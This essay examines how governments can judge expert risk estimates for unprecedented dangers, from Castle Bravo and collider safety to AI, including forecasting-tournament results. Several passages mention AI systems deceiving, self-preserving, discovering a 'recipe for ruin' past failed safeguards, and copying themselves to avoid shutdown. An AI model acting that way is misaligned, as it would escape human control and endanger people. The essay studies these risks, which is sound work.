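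Ernest Rutherford was among the best-qualified people to judge whether atoms could supply power. He had discovered the atomic nucleus, and in 1932 two of his colleagues at Cambridge had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Yet in September 1933 he told a meeting of the British Association that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". His reasoning was sound for the methods he knew. A proton that hit a nucleus could release more energy than it carried, but so few protons hit a nucleus that the process used far more energy than it produced.

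Rutherford was wrong because he didn't know about the mechanism of a nuclear chain reaction. A neutron has no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel it, and when it splits a uranium nucleus, the split releases more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in Rutherford's laboratory in 1932, but nobody discovered fission until the end of 1938. Leo Szilard thought of a chain reaction soon after reading about Rutherford's speech, but he did not yet know which element would sustain one. No adviser in 1933 could have given a government the full answer, because fission was still unknown.

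The early estimate of the lithium-7 cross-section was a simpler mistake. The physicist who made it knew about the reaction but underestimated its size. Others at Los Alamos corrected the number within months, once they had a reason to examine it.

These errors have different remedies. Officials who consulted experts in the wrong field can consult others, and researchers can correct a wrong number by measuring again, but only new research or luck will reveal a mechanism nobody has thought of. An official who hears a confident estimate can't easily tell which of these errors it might contain.

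### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a way to allow for such errors without knowing what they are. Their subject is *argument failure*, the possibility that the theory, model or calculation behind a risk estimate is itself wrong. Suppose that a scientific report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. According to Ord and his colleagues, this is really the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A mean that the argument is sound. The overall probability is then:

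P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(X|A) is the chance of catastrophe given a sound argument, which is the figure in the report. The second half of the formula adds the danger that remains if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues suppose that there is a one in a thousand chance of failure and, if the argument does fail, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe:

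P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

The total risk is about one in a million, or a thousand times the claimed risk. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed, so lowering the report's own estimate would barely change the total. If more refined physics reduced that estimate to one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million. The same would be true if the report called the catastrophe impossible, since that claim also assumes that the argument is sound.

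To estimate how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues split soundness into three parts. The underlying theory must be adequate (T), the model must apply it adequately to the case (M), and the calculations must be correct (C):

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

The paper's examples of failed theories include Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. He calculated how long the planet had been cooling, but did not know that radioactive decay supplies extra heat. For a failed calculation, the paper cites the Mars spacecraft that NASA lost in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Its main example of a failed model is Castle Bravo, in the lithium-7 version that Bates and Chadwick reject. The paper's argument does not depend on that example, but its inclusion shows that careful authors can repeat a mistaken account.

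Ord and colleagues also cite error rates from other fields. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if every paper were scrutinised as closely as those in leading journals. Hospital staff make dosing errors in roughly 1% to 2% of cases, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. Neither figure directly measures how often physicists get safety arguments wrong. Ord and colleagues accept that the hard sciences may be less prone to error, but they also point out that retractions catch only some serious flaws.

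When a report puts a risk at one in a billion, the true figure can be only slightly lower but could be much higher. Ord and colleagues therefore argue that extra uncertainty should raise such an estimate, though they accept that in general it could also lower one. For larger risks the correction hardly matters, and might change an estimate of 10% to 10.001%. They also apply this reasoning to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that their method was wrong and the report's figure should stand, the remaining 10% would raise the estimate from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

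### Safety reports on particle colliders

Particle colliders smash particles together at close to the speed of light. Some people have feared that the collisions could destroy the Earth by creating a black hole or a *strangelet*, a clump of hypothetical matter that converts ordinary matter into more of itself. These fears led to lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, which began colliding protons in 2009.

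The main reassurance comes from cosmic rays, natural particles that have been hitting the Moon, the stars and the Earth's atmosphere for billions of years. Many have more energy than any collider can supply, so if such collisions were dangerous, we would expect to see the damage. The comparison is imperfect because the products of a cosmic-ray collision usually fly away at high speed, while a collider might produce something slow enough to stay and interact with the Earth.

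In a 1999 analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State, physicists put the risk from strangelets at less than two in a billion for each year of operation. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the physicists' argument. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of failing, far larger than the risk it was meant to measure.

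The experts had missed a flaw in an important safety argument. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. They corrected the argument with evidence on when planets form and put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year. The experts' conclusion survived, and the new limit on the risk was lower than the old one. The episode supports Ord and colleagues on how often arguments fail, but it also shows that a failed argument can have a true conclusion.

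The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano dealt with the black-hole fear in a 2008 study for the Large Hadron Collider. They built three layers of argument, each of which still offers protection if the ones before it fail:

1. Several physical theories imply that any tiny black hole would decay almost at once.
2. If it did not decay, it would probably keep its electric charge. Cosmic rays would then have produced charged black holes that the Earth would stop, and the Earth's survival would be evidence against the danger.
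3. If it were both stable and neutral, it would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or belong to a type that would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no risk "of any significance whatsoever", but gave no probability. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano did speak of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. On Ord and colleagues' analysis, a number that small can only be the risk assuming the argument is sound, because no human argument is reliable enough to justify it as an overall probability.

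Ord and colleagues praised the study's layered structure but did not think it settled the matter. Destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people at the time, so if society were willing to accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the chance of disaster would have to be below about one in 6.5 million. Even if the safety argument had, generously, only a one in 10,000 chance of failing, the chance of disaster given failure would have to be below about 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume that without a further argument. They wanted specialists from outside theoretical physics to help assess the risk, partly because physics does not determine how many deaths are acceptable or how to value future generations.

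The collider's record since then can't settle the dispute. It shows that the machine is not extremely dangerous, but less than two decades of safe operation can't distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in a billion. The point about survivors also applies here.

### How much the formula can prove

Castle Bravo and Rutherford's speech are famous because they are dramatic, so they don't show how often expert calculations fail. Engineers often calculate the behaviour of things that nobody has built before, and few people write about the ones that work as planned. But Ord and colleagues' argument doesn't require a high failure rate. One error in a thousand calculations would be an excellent record, but that rate is still a million times larger than one in a billion.

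The calculation that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere is the best example in favour of expert judgement, because it was right about the most important question. This was more than luck, since its assumptions greatly exaggerated the danger. Still, one correct answer can't show whether such arguments fail once in a thousand times or once in a million. The Castle Bravo test's yield was more than twice the prediction, and an error of that size would have eliminated a safety factor of 1.6. Much of the real protection came from the assumption about how readily nitrogen reacts and from the physical limits on bombs.

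Independent arguments can greatly reduce the risk of error. If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing, and the failures are unrelated, both will fail only one time in a million. In practice the failures are rarely unrelated, because the same physicists use the same theories and read the same papers. If there is a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake that invalidates both arguments, the chance that both fail is at least that high, however good each is separately. It was therefore useful that Livermore checked the Bravo calculation with different codes, though the two laboratories still rely on much of the same physics.

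The weakest part of the formula is P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, because nobody knows how to measure it. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what value to give it in the collider case. The result depends heavily on this guess, even with a claimed risk of one in a billion and a one in a thousand chance of argument failure:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument fails | Overall chance of catastrophe |
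|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

A physicist could reasonably choose one of the lower rows for the collider. Even without the safety report, a disaster would require several speculative things to be true together, such as black holes that form easily, never decay, lose their charge and grow quickly. Ord and colleagues reason similarly that dropping a pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world as not dropping it, because there is no plausible way for the drop to do so. The formula shows that a report claiming a risk of one in a billion needs to explain what would keep people safe if its main argument were wrong, though it does not show that the true risk is one in a million.

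Having to guess the term is not a good reason to ignore it, either. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that risk managers have always had to work with imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from experts' judgement. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers said they were aiming for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about one in 100 launches. The engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on, but their rough figure was far closer to the shuttle programme's final record of two shuttles lost in 135 flights.

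Price's main principle is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. Someone who wants to dismiss a danger to everyone therefore has to be far more certain than someone who merely wants it investigated. Price applies this to AI, noting that leading researchers disagree about the danger and that the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny". If the argument behind an estimate that large is wrong, the danger could be well below what the worried researchers think or well above it, whereas an error behind a tiny estimate would mostly mean the danger is higher. AI researchers also have no accepted equivalent of the nitrogen calculation, which still came out safe with every doubtful number pushed in the dangerous direction.

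## Which field holds the relevant expertise

The Los Alamos physicists who asked whether a bomb could ignite the air knew that the question belonged to nuclear physics. It is harder to say who should judge when AI will transform society, or how dangerous that will be. In his 2021 essay *AI Timelines*, Holden Karnofsky argues that no field of experts is devoted to such questions. Karnofsky was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on large-scale risks. He put the chance of *transformative AI*, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a "new, qualitatively different future", at more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060.

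An estimate like this draws on several subjects, and no single job or degree covers them all. Comparing an AI system with a human brain takes neuroscience as well as computer science. Whether AI could make the world economy grow by more than 30% a year is a question for growth economists and economic historians. Philosophers of probability can help work out what to expect if all we know is how long people have been trying and how much they have spent.

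Karnofsky thinks that building powerful AI systems is a different skill from forecasting when they will arrive, though AI researchers are the obvious people to ask. He compares relying on them alone to relying on solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. He also saw signs that they weren't thinking very hard about the question, since some of them gave much later dates when a survey asked a slightly different version of it. His comparison underrates one advantage of researchers, which is that they see new systems before anyone else does, but this helps most with forecasts for the next year or two.

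Karnofsky gives three reasons for acting before experts reach a consensus. A new field might take decades to mature, and transformative AI might arrive sooner. An idea that people take seriously also attracts better criticism, so acting on it is a good way to find out whether it is wrong. Finally, anyone who always waits for a consensus will never be among the first to notice an important problem.

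The argument about time is the strongest, but how much it justifies depends on how much would be lost by acting. It easily supports funding research, but a ban on a useful technology needs a stronger case. The argument about criticism is a reason to publicise a claim and test it, not to believe it. The last argument would apply equally well to a false alarm. Karnofsky accepts this, and says some risk of self-delusion is worth taking after a person has looked hard for flaws and found none.

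### What has grown up since 2021

Much of what Karnofsky found missing now exists in some form. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. Britain set up a government AI safety institute in 2023, and several other countries followed. About 100 experts review the evidence for the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. Its first two editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026.

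This is a real research community, but its members have had feedback on only some of their questions. A government tester who predicts that a model can break into a computer network can find out within days whether the prediction was right, and a forecaster who predicts models' test scores for next year can find out then. Both can become experts by performance. Nobody has had feedback on whether people can keep control of a system that outperforms them at nearly everything, and the 2025 International AI Safety Report recorded that some experts considered loss of control implausible while others considered it likely. The field is young and has tested expertise in measuring current systems, but its members have not yet shown that this expertise extends to the systems that worry people most.

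### Bundles of intuition

Nielsen, a physicist by training, suggests that experts disagree about these dangers partly because each profession gives its members a different "bundle of intuition". People acquire these intuitions over thousands of hours of training and can't easily convey them in an argument. He suspects that many economists find existential risk unconvincing because they have little feeling for how much power lies hidden in the physical world. He adds that physicists and chemists often have equally poor intuitions about scarcity.

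Nielsen's main example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world is governed very differently by then. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population. He thinks the present world is exposed because states can't reliably stop individuals from doing forbidden things, countries can't reliably stop each other, and some of the world's billions of people will want to cause destruction. Nielsen uses a more extreme version, in which the dangerous technology, which he calls a "recipe for ruin", is also cheap and easy to make.

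Nielsen uses fire to counter the common feeling that such a recipe must be impossible because large effects need large causes. One person can start a fire for nothing, yet Americans spent about $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion to fire. Others argue that if a small arrangement of matter could destroy the world, it would already have formed by chance. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, replies that this rules out only arrangements simple enough to form by chance, and that a designer could make far more complicated ones.

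Physics does not always settle such questions. Nielsen once asked on Twitter what would happen if someone fired an electron at the Earth with an energy of 10^60 electronvolts. Even the people with relevant expertise disagreed, perhaps because a good answer would need a theory of quantum gravity that nobody has.

The evidence for the claim about professions is thin, since it comes mainly from Nielsen's own conversations. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance. He is an economist, as Nielsen would predict, but he also trained in physics. Differences in training also can't explain why Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton fear AI while Yann LeCun does not. All three spent their careers on neural networks, and LeCun worked under Hinton in Toronto and later alongside Bengio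 at Bell Labs.

### Three persuasion paradoxes

Sceptics reasonably ask for a detailed account of how a superhuman AI could cause a catastrophe. Nielsen gives three reasons why it is hard to supply one, which he calls persuasion paradoxes:

1. The most convincing argument would describe a working path to extinction, and publishing it would create the danger.
2. A strong enough argument would change what people do, and so prevent the disaster it predicts.
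3. Any path that people can describe in detail does not need superhuman intelligence.

Nielsen admits that these obstacles would exist whether the fears were well founded or "total baloney". They can therefore make the lack of a detailed scenario weaker evidence against the danger, but they can't make it evidence for the danger. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, then looks for a detailed published scenario and finds none. If a real danger would have produced one half the time, the estimate should fall to about 5%. If the obstacles mean that a real danger would produce one only 5% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 9.5%.

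The three obstacles also differ in strength. Officials can get round the problem of publication by hearing evidence in private, as Roosevelt did when Szilard and Einstein warned him about the atomic bomb. The paradox about prevention leaves gaps in experts' track records, because nobody can check a forecast of disaster that people acted to avoid. But experts can still make a good argument for acting. Scientists persuaded governments to restrict the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the success of those restrictions did not weaken the argument for them.

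The point about superhuman intelligence is harder to answer. A beginner can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without knowing which moves will beat them, so predicting an outcome doesn't always require knowing the steps that lead to it. But the beginner's confidence comes from thousands of earlier games between weak and strong players. People who expect to lose to a superhuman AI have to argue from looser comparisons, such as humans' power over other animals.

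### Trespassing on other fields

A specialist who answers the whole question alone will usually have to go beyond what she knows. Ballantyne (2019) uses the term "epistemic trespassing" for experts passing judgement on questions in a field where they lack expertise. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. When medical researchers tested the idea and found that it didn't work, he accused them of fraud and careless science.

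Ballantyne thinks that ordinary researchers trespass too, because many questions are *hybridized*, meaning that a reliable answer needs evidence or skills from more than one field. Explaining the extinction of the dinosaurs, for instance, requires palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Questions about transformative AI are at least as mixed. A computer scientist who predicts mass unemployment relies on economics, and an economist who dismisses the prediction relies on a view of what AI systems will be able to do.

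Experts who trespass on another field often assume that their skills will carry over. Ballantyne describes a 1941 experiment in which schoolboys shot at an underwater target that appeared slightly out of place because water bends light. When the experimenters changed the target's depth, boys who had learned how refraction works adjusted faster than boys who had not. Their knowledge transferred because the same principle governed both tasks. In another study, researchers told pupils that there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship and asked how old the captain was. About three-quarters gave a number. They had used a familiar method where it did not apply, much as Admiral Leahy did with his expertise in explosives. With a new technology, it may be impossible to know in advance whether an expert's skills will carry over.

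Ballantyne accepts that people may investigate other fields, but wants them to be less confident in their conclusions, learn the other field, or work with someone who knows it. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognise, but say that they must also know whom to defer to and when. *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, objects that Ballantyne has not shown that trespassing is bad for society on balance. The history of the theory that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs offers some support for this objection. The physicist Luis Alvarez helped to develop the theory, although he did so with his son Walter, a geologist, and two chemists, the kind of collaboration that Ballantyne recommends.

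Pauling's readers could ask cancer specialists whether he was right. On transformative AI, a government can find people who know more about each part of the subject than an expert speaking outside their own field, but it can't find anyone who has mastered the whole subject.

### Choosing between Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Officials therefore often have to choose between rival experts without being experts themselves. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

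1. the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals';
2. how many other experts agree with each of them;
3. assessments of their expertise by others, including formal credentials;
4. their interests and biases;
5. their track records.

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun make a good test because they shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and disagree in public. Hinton puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10% to 20%. He told a conference in August 2025 that developers should try to give AI something like a mother's instinct to protect her child, because a mother controlled by her baby was the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. LeCun replied on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of his own long-standing proposal to build systems that can only pursue the goals people give them, within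 fixed limits. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop AI that explains the world without acting in it, and warned that AI systems already showed signs of deception and self-preservation.

A novice can't easily check these arguments, because many of their premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only people in the field can tell whether they are true. He suggests watching the debate instead. If one expert answers every objection and the other can't, the first probably knows more. That doesn't help here, because each side has replies and nobody has tested either Hinton's proposal or LeCun's on a superhuman system.

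A careful novice can still notice when an argument doesn't address the claim it is meant to refute. LeCun has long argued that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. If he is right, the danger may be further away, but other kinds of systems could still be dangerous. Nielsen compares replies like LeCun's to trying to refute a claim about rockets by discussing bicycles.

The number of people who side with Hinton and Bengio may be weak evidence that they are right. Both signed a public statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Tens of thousands of others signed, but most were not AI researchers, and Goldman warns that numbers can mislead even among experts. If a guru's followers believe whatever he tells them, their agreement adds no evidence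 beyond his own word. Many signatories may have been persuaded by the same few arguments, perhaps Hinton's and Bengio's own.

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun have similar credentials, although Hinton also won a Nobel Prize in 2024. Their prizes reward work on neural networks, and no committee can certify anyone's ability to predict what superhuman AI would do. Their interests don't settle the matter either. LeCun worked for Meta until late 2025 and then started a company to develop an alternative to language models, while Bengio leads an organisation whose purpose depends on the danger being real. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. Nielsen thinks it is too glib to explain the researchers' views by self-interest, since many worried researchers have given up large sums of money and the sceptics also want to stay alive.

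Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun have impressive track records, but none on the survival of humanity. All three kept working on neural networks when most of their colleagues had lost interest, and they were right. Hinton and LeCun have also each made a well-known wrong prediction about what AI would do next. Hinton overestimated AI in 2016, when he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still need radiologists. LeCun underestimated AI in 2022, when he said that no system trained only on text would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models were soon answering such questions correctly. One failed prediction each is far too little evidence to rank them.

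The lack of a track record also weakens the other kinds of evidence. Credentials mean most when the people who award them can check the candidate's answers. Agreement among experts counts only if there is some reason to think each of them is reliable. Even winning a debate is a sign of knowledge only because the better-informed side tends to argue better on questions with known answers. A novice can still use evidence about experts' interests, but only to decide whom to trust less.

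Climate science went through a similar period. Nielsen recalls that in the early 20th century, Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström reached opposite conclusions about whether human emissions could warm the planet, because they trusted different simple models. Studying the two men would not have settled the question. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s.

### Dividing the problem into parts

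The best reply to all this is that nobody needs to master the whole problem if established fields have mastered its parts. Open Philanthropy tried this. As Karnofsky describes, it commissioned separate reports and had machine-learning researchers review the one on the cost of training a brain-sized system and economists review the one on growth. Some reviewers disagreed significantly with the reports, but he did not think any of their objections showed that the reports conflicted with a clear expert consensus.

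A single field's expertise can be enough when one part of a technology is dangerous by itself. Mirror bacteria would be copies of ordinary bacteria in which every molecule is replaced by its mirror image. Some biologists think that immune systems would fail to recognise them, so they could spread unchecked and cause mass extinctions. Nielsen reports that many of the scientists who had been working towards mirror life published a warning in 2024 and publicly gave up the work. They recognised an unprecedented danger in their own field before anyone had built the organism. This is strong evidence against the claim that mastery of an established field never transfers to unprecedented risks.

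The danger from AI is harder to divide. Nielsen describes one route to disaster with four steps, and their probabilities can be multiplied:

P(disaster) = P(E) × P(D|E) × P(G|E, D) × P(U|E, D, G)

An AI system could lead to ruin in four steps. A cheap recipe for ruin has to exist, the system has to discover it, the system's safeguards have to fail to keep it from people, and somebody has to use it. If each step has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all four is about 41%. If each has a 50% chance, it is about 6%. Moderate disagreements about each step can therefore produce a large disagreement about the overall risk.

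| Step | Who knows most about it | What they have not been able to test |
|---|---|---|
| A recipe exists | Physicists, chemists, biologists | Mechanisms that nobody has discovered |
| AI discovers it | AI researchers and scientists in the relevant field | The abilities of superhuman systems |
| Safeguards fail | Computer security and AI safety researchers | Safeguards on systems more capable than their testers |
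| Somebody uses it | Historians, criminologists, intelligence analysts | Behaviour when mass destruction is cheap |

Historians can contribute evidence to the last step. For example, Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leaders wanted to bring about an apocalypse, made and released sarin gas in the 1990s. But the historian is being asked how people would behave if they had a weapon that nobody can yet describe. Ballantyne points out that a narrower question may also be "hybridized", meaning that it needs expertise from more than one field, and most of the narrower questions here are. He also notes that specialists can stay within their fields by making modest, conditional claims. A virologist can say how far a virus with certain properties would spread without claiming to know whether an AI system could design it.

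Conditional claims of this kind are among the most useful things established fields can offer a government. Somebody still has to combine them, decide how the steps affect one another, and check whether the list leaves out another route to disaster. No established field trains people to do that for superhuman AI, so a government can't judge the combined estimate by the credentials of the specialists who supplied its parts.

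## How well experts have forecast catastrophe and AI progress

A government that can't judge an estimate of AI risk by the forecasters' credentials might judge it by their past accuracy. To collect the evidence for this, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, which Philip Tetlock helped to organise. Participants forecast disasters up to 2100 and dozens of events only a few years away. If the people who did best on the near events agreed about the distant ones, officials would have a reason to believe them.

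The tournament ran from June to October and had 169 participants, who were either superforecasters or experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but other published accounts report 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Over four stages, participants made forecasts, wrote out their reasons, argued in teams and revised their forecasts. Nobody could be rewarded after human extinction for having predicted it, so the institute tried paying bonuses for persuasive explanations combined with accurate predictions of other participants' forecasts.

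The institute published the overall estimates in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The AI figures below come from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a report on a follow-up study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. A catastrophe here means the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years.

| Median estimate of the chance by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
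| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% (AI experts) | 2.13% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% (AI experts) | 0.38% |

The groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for AI tended to give them for nuclear weapons and biological threats too, although these dangers have little in common technically. The estimates may therefore partly reflect a general outlook, such as how fragile someone thinks societies are, rather than knowledge of each danger.

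The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which pays a lot of attention to existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Around half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. People willing to spend months debating existential risk may not be typical of their fields, so the 3% figure is a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe.

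Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that this would be puzzling if people had been weighing the evidence methodically, but less so if people look for support for what they already believe when events are unlikely to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

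### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse. They scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the gap between an average performer and someone in the bottom 3%.

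Individual participants did not beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. As in Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, these rules were hard to beat, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not clearly beat extending the trend.

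AI was the main exception to slow change, and both groups underestimated its progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
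| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold-medal standard in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

In 2022 the superforecasters expected an AI system to win Olympiad gold in 2035 and the experts expected it in 2030, so the superforecasters were wrong by about ten years and the experts by about five.

All four results come from the same surprise, that language models improved much faster than most people expected, so they are weaker evidence of the experts' skill than four separate successes would be. If the results were independent, we could multiply the experts' advantage on each one, and the experts would have given the whole set of outcomes about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If we count them as a single result, the advantage is only about 2.5 to 1, which is a reason to listen to the experts about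 the pace of AI, but not an overwhelming one.

Forecasts about climate technology are a further reason for caution. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters here because they expected faster progress. They also expected faster progress in AI, where it made them more accurate. They may have understood AI better, or specialists may tend to expect fast progress in the technologies they study.

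### Accurate forecasters disagree about extinction

The most important result for governing unprecedented risks is that participants' accuracy on the 38 near-term questions had little relation to their estimates of various disasters by 2100. When the Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates, the correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant.

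Knight suggested judging forecasters by their own records when a case has no precedent. The tournament provided such records for more than a hundred well-informed people, and neither those who thought the danger was high nor those who thought it was low had the better record. An official who relied only on the most accurate forecasters would still have no reason to prefer a high estimate to a low one.

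Noise could partly explain the result. Participants' scores were close together, and 38 questions may be too few to distinguish skill from luck. If so, the next large batch of questions, due to be resolved in 2030, should help. One is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

Near and distant forecasts may also need different skills, in which case more questions of the same kind won't help. Knowing the current trend can be enough to forecast well over two years, but a forecast for 2100 depends on whether and when that trend breaks. Rosenberg and colleagues note that most research on forecasting skill covers political questions less than two years ahead. They also cite a newer study by Tetlock, in which experts beat simple extrapolation on some slow-moving political questions even 25 years ahead,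 though they were much less accurate than at short range. Experts therefore seem to have some long-range skill, at least where similar changes have happened before.

### Eight weeks of argument

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the two sides had never properly understood each other. In April and May 2023, the institute tested this with an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI, mostly safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that Karnofsky helped run, paid for the project and recommended many of the worried participants.

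Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants, some sceptical of AI risk and others worried about it, to estimate the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined this as extinction, or a collapse so severe that humanity would not recover for at least a million years. The median sceptic then spent 80 hours reading, writing and arguing, while the median worried participant spent 31 hours. Participants also held one-to-one video calls every two weeks and tried to summarise each other's views.

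By the end, the worried group's median had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of even this small change came from the discussion. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the political response to recent advances. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to pay attention.

Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the deadlock, because each side could describe the other's best arguments fairly accurately. Some of their other forecasts were also closer than their headline figures. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or very low human well-being.

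Much of the dispute was about timing. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median worried participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many untested steps. The worried participants started from what happened to other large animals after humans arrived, and gave more weight to theory. These starting points are assumptions rather than technical knowledge that one side lacked, so it is hard to see which specialist an official could ask to settle the dispute.

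### The search for a decisive question

The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their estimates. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and participants made quick forecasts on 33 questions and detailed forecasts on four. Most of the questions are about what will happen by 2030.

The question whose answer was most likely to bring the sides together was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading systems could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the outside world. The median worried participant thought this 25% likely and the median sceptic 1%.

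Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its value with a sceptic they call Blake and a worried participant they call Yael. Blake put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If METR found the abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, so the gap would grow to about 30.3 points. If METR did not find them, Yael would come down to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to 19.2. Combining their own forecasts gives about a 22% chance that METR will find the abilities, so the gap they should expect afterwards is:

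(0.22 × 30.3) + (0.78 × 19.2) ≈ 21.6 points

The best crux in the project would therefore close the gap by only about one percentage point, or roughly 5% of the gap. The effect could be this small even if the participants weren't stubborn, because a person's present estimate should equal the average of the estimates she expects to hold later, weighted by how likely each is. A sceptic at 0.1% can't consistently give herself more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, so no question could be expected to move her far.

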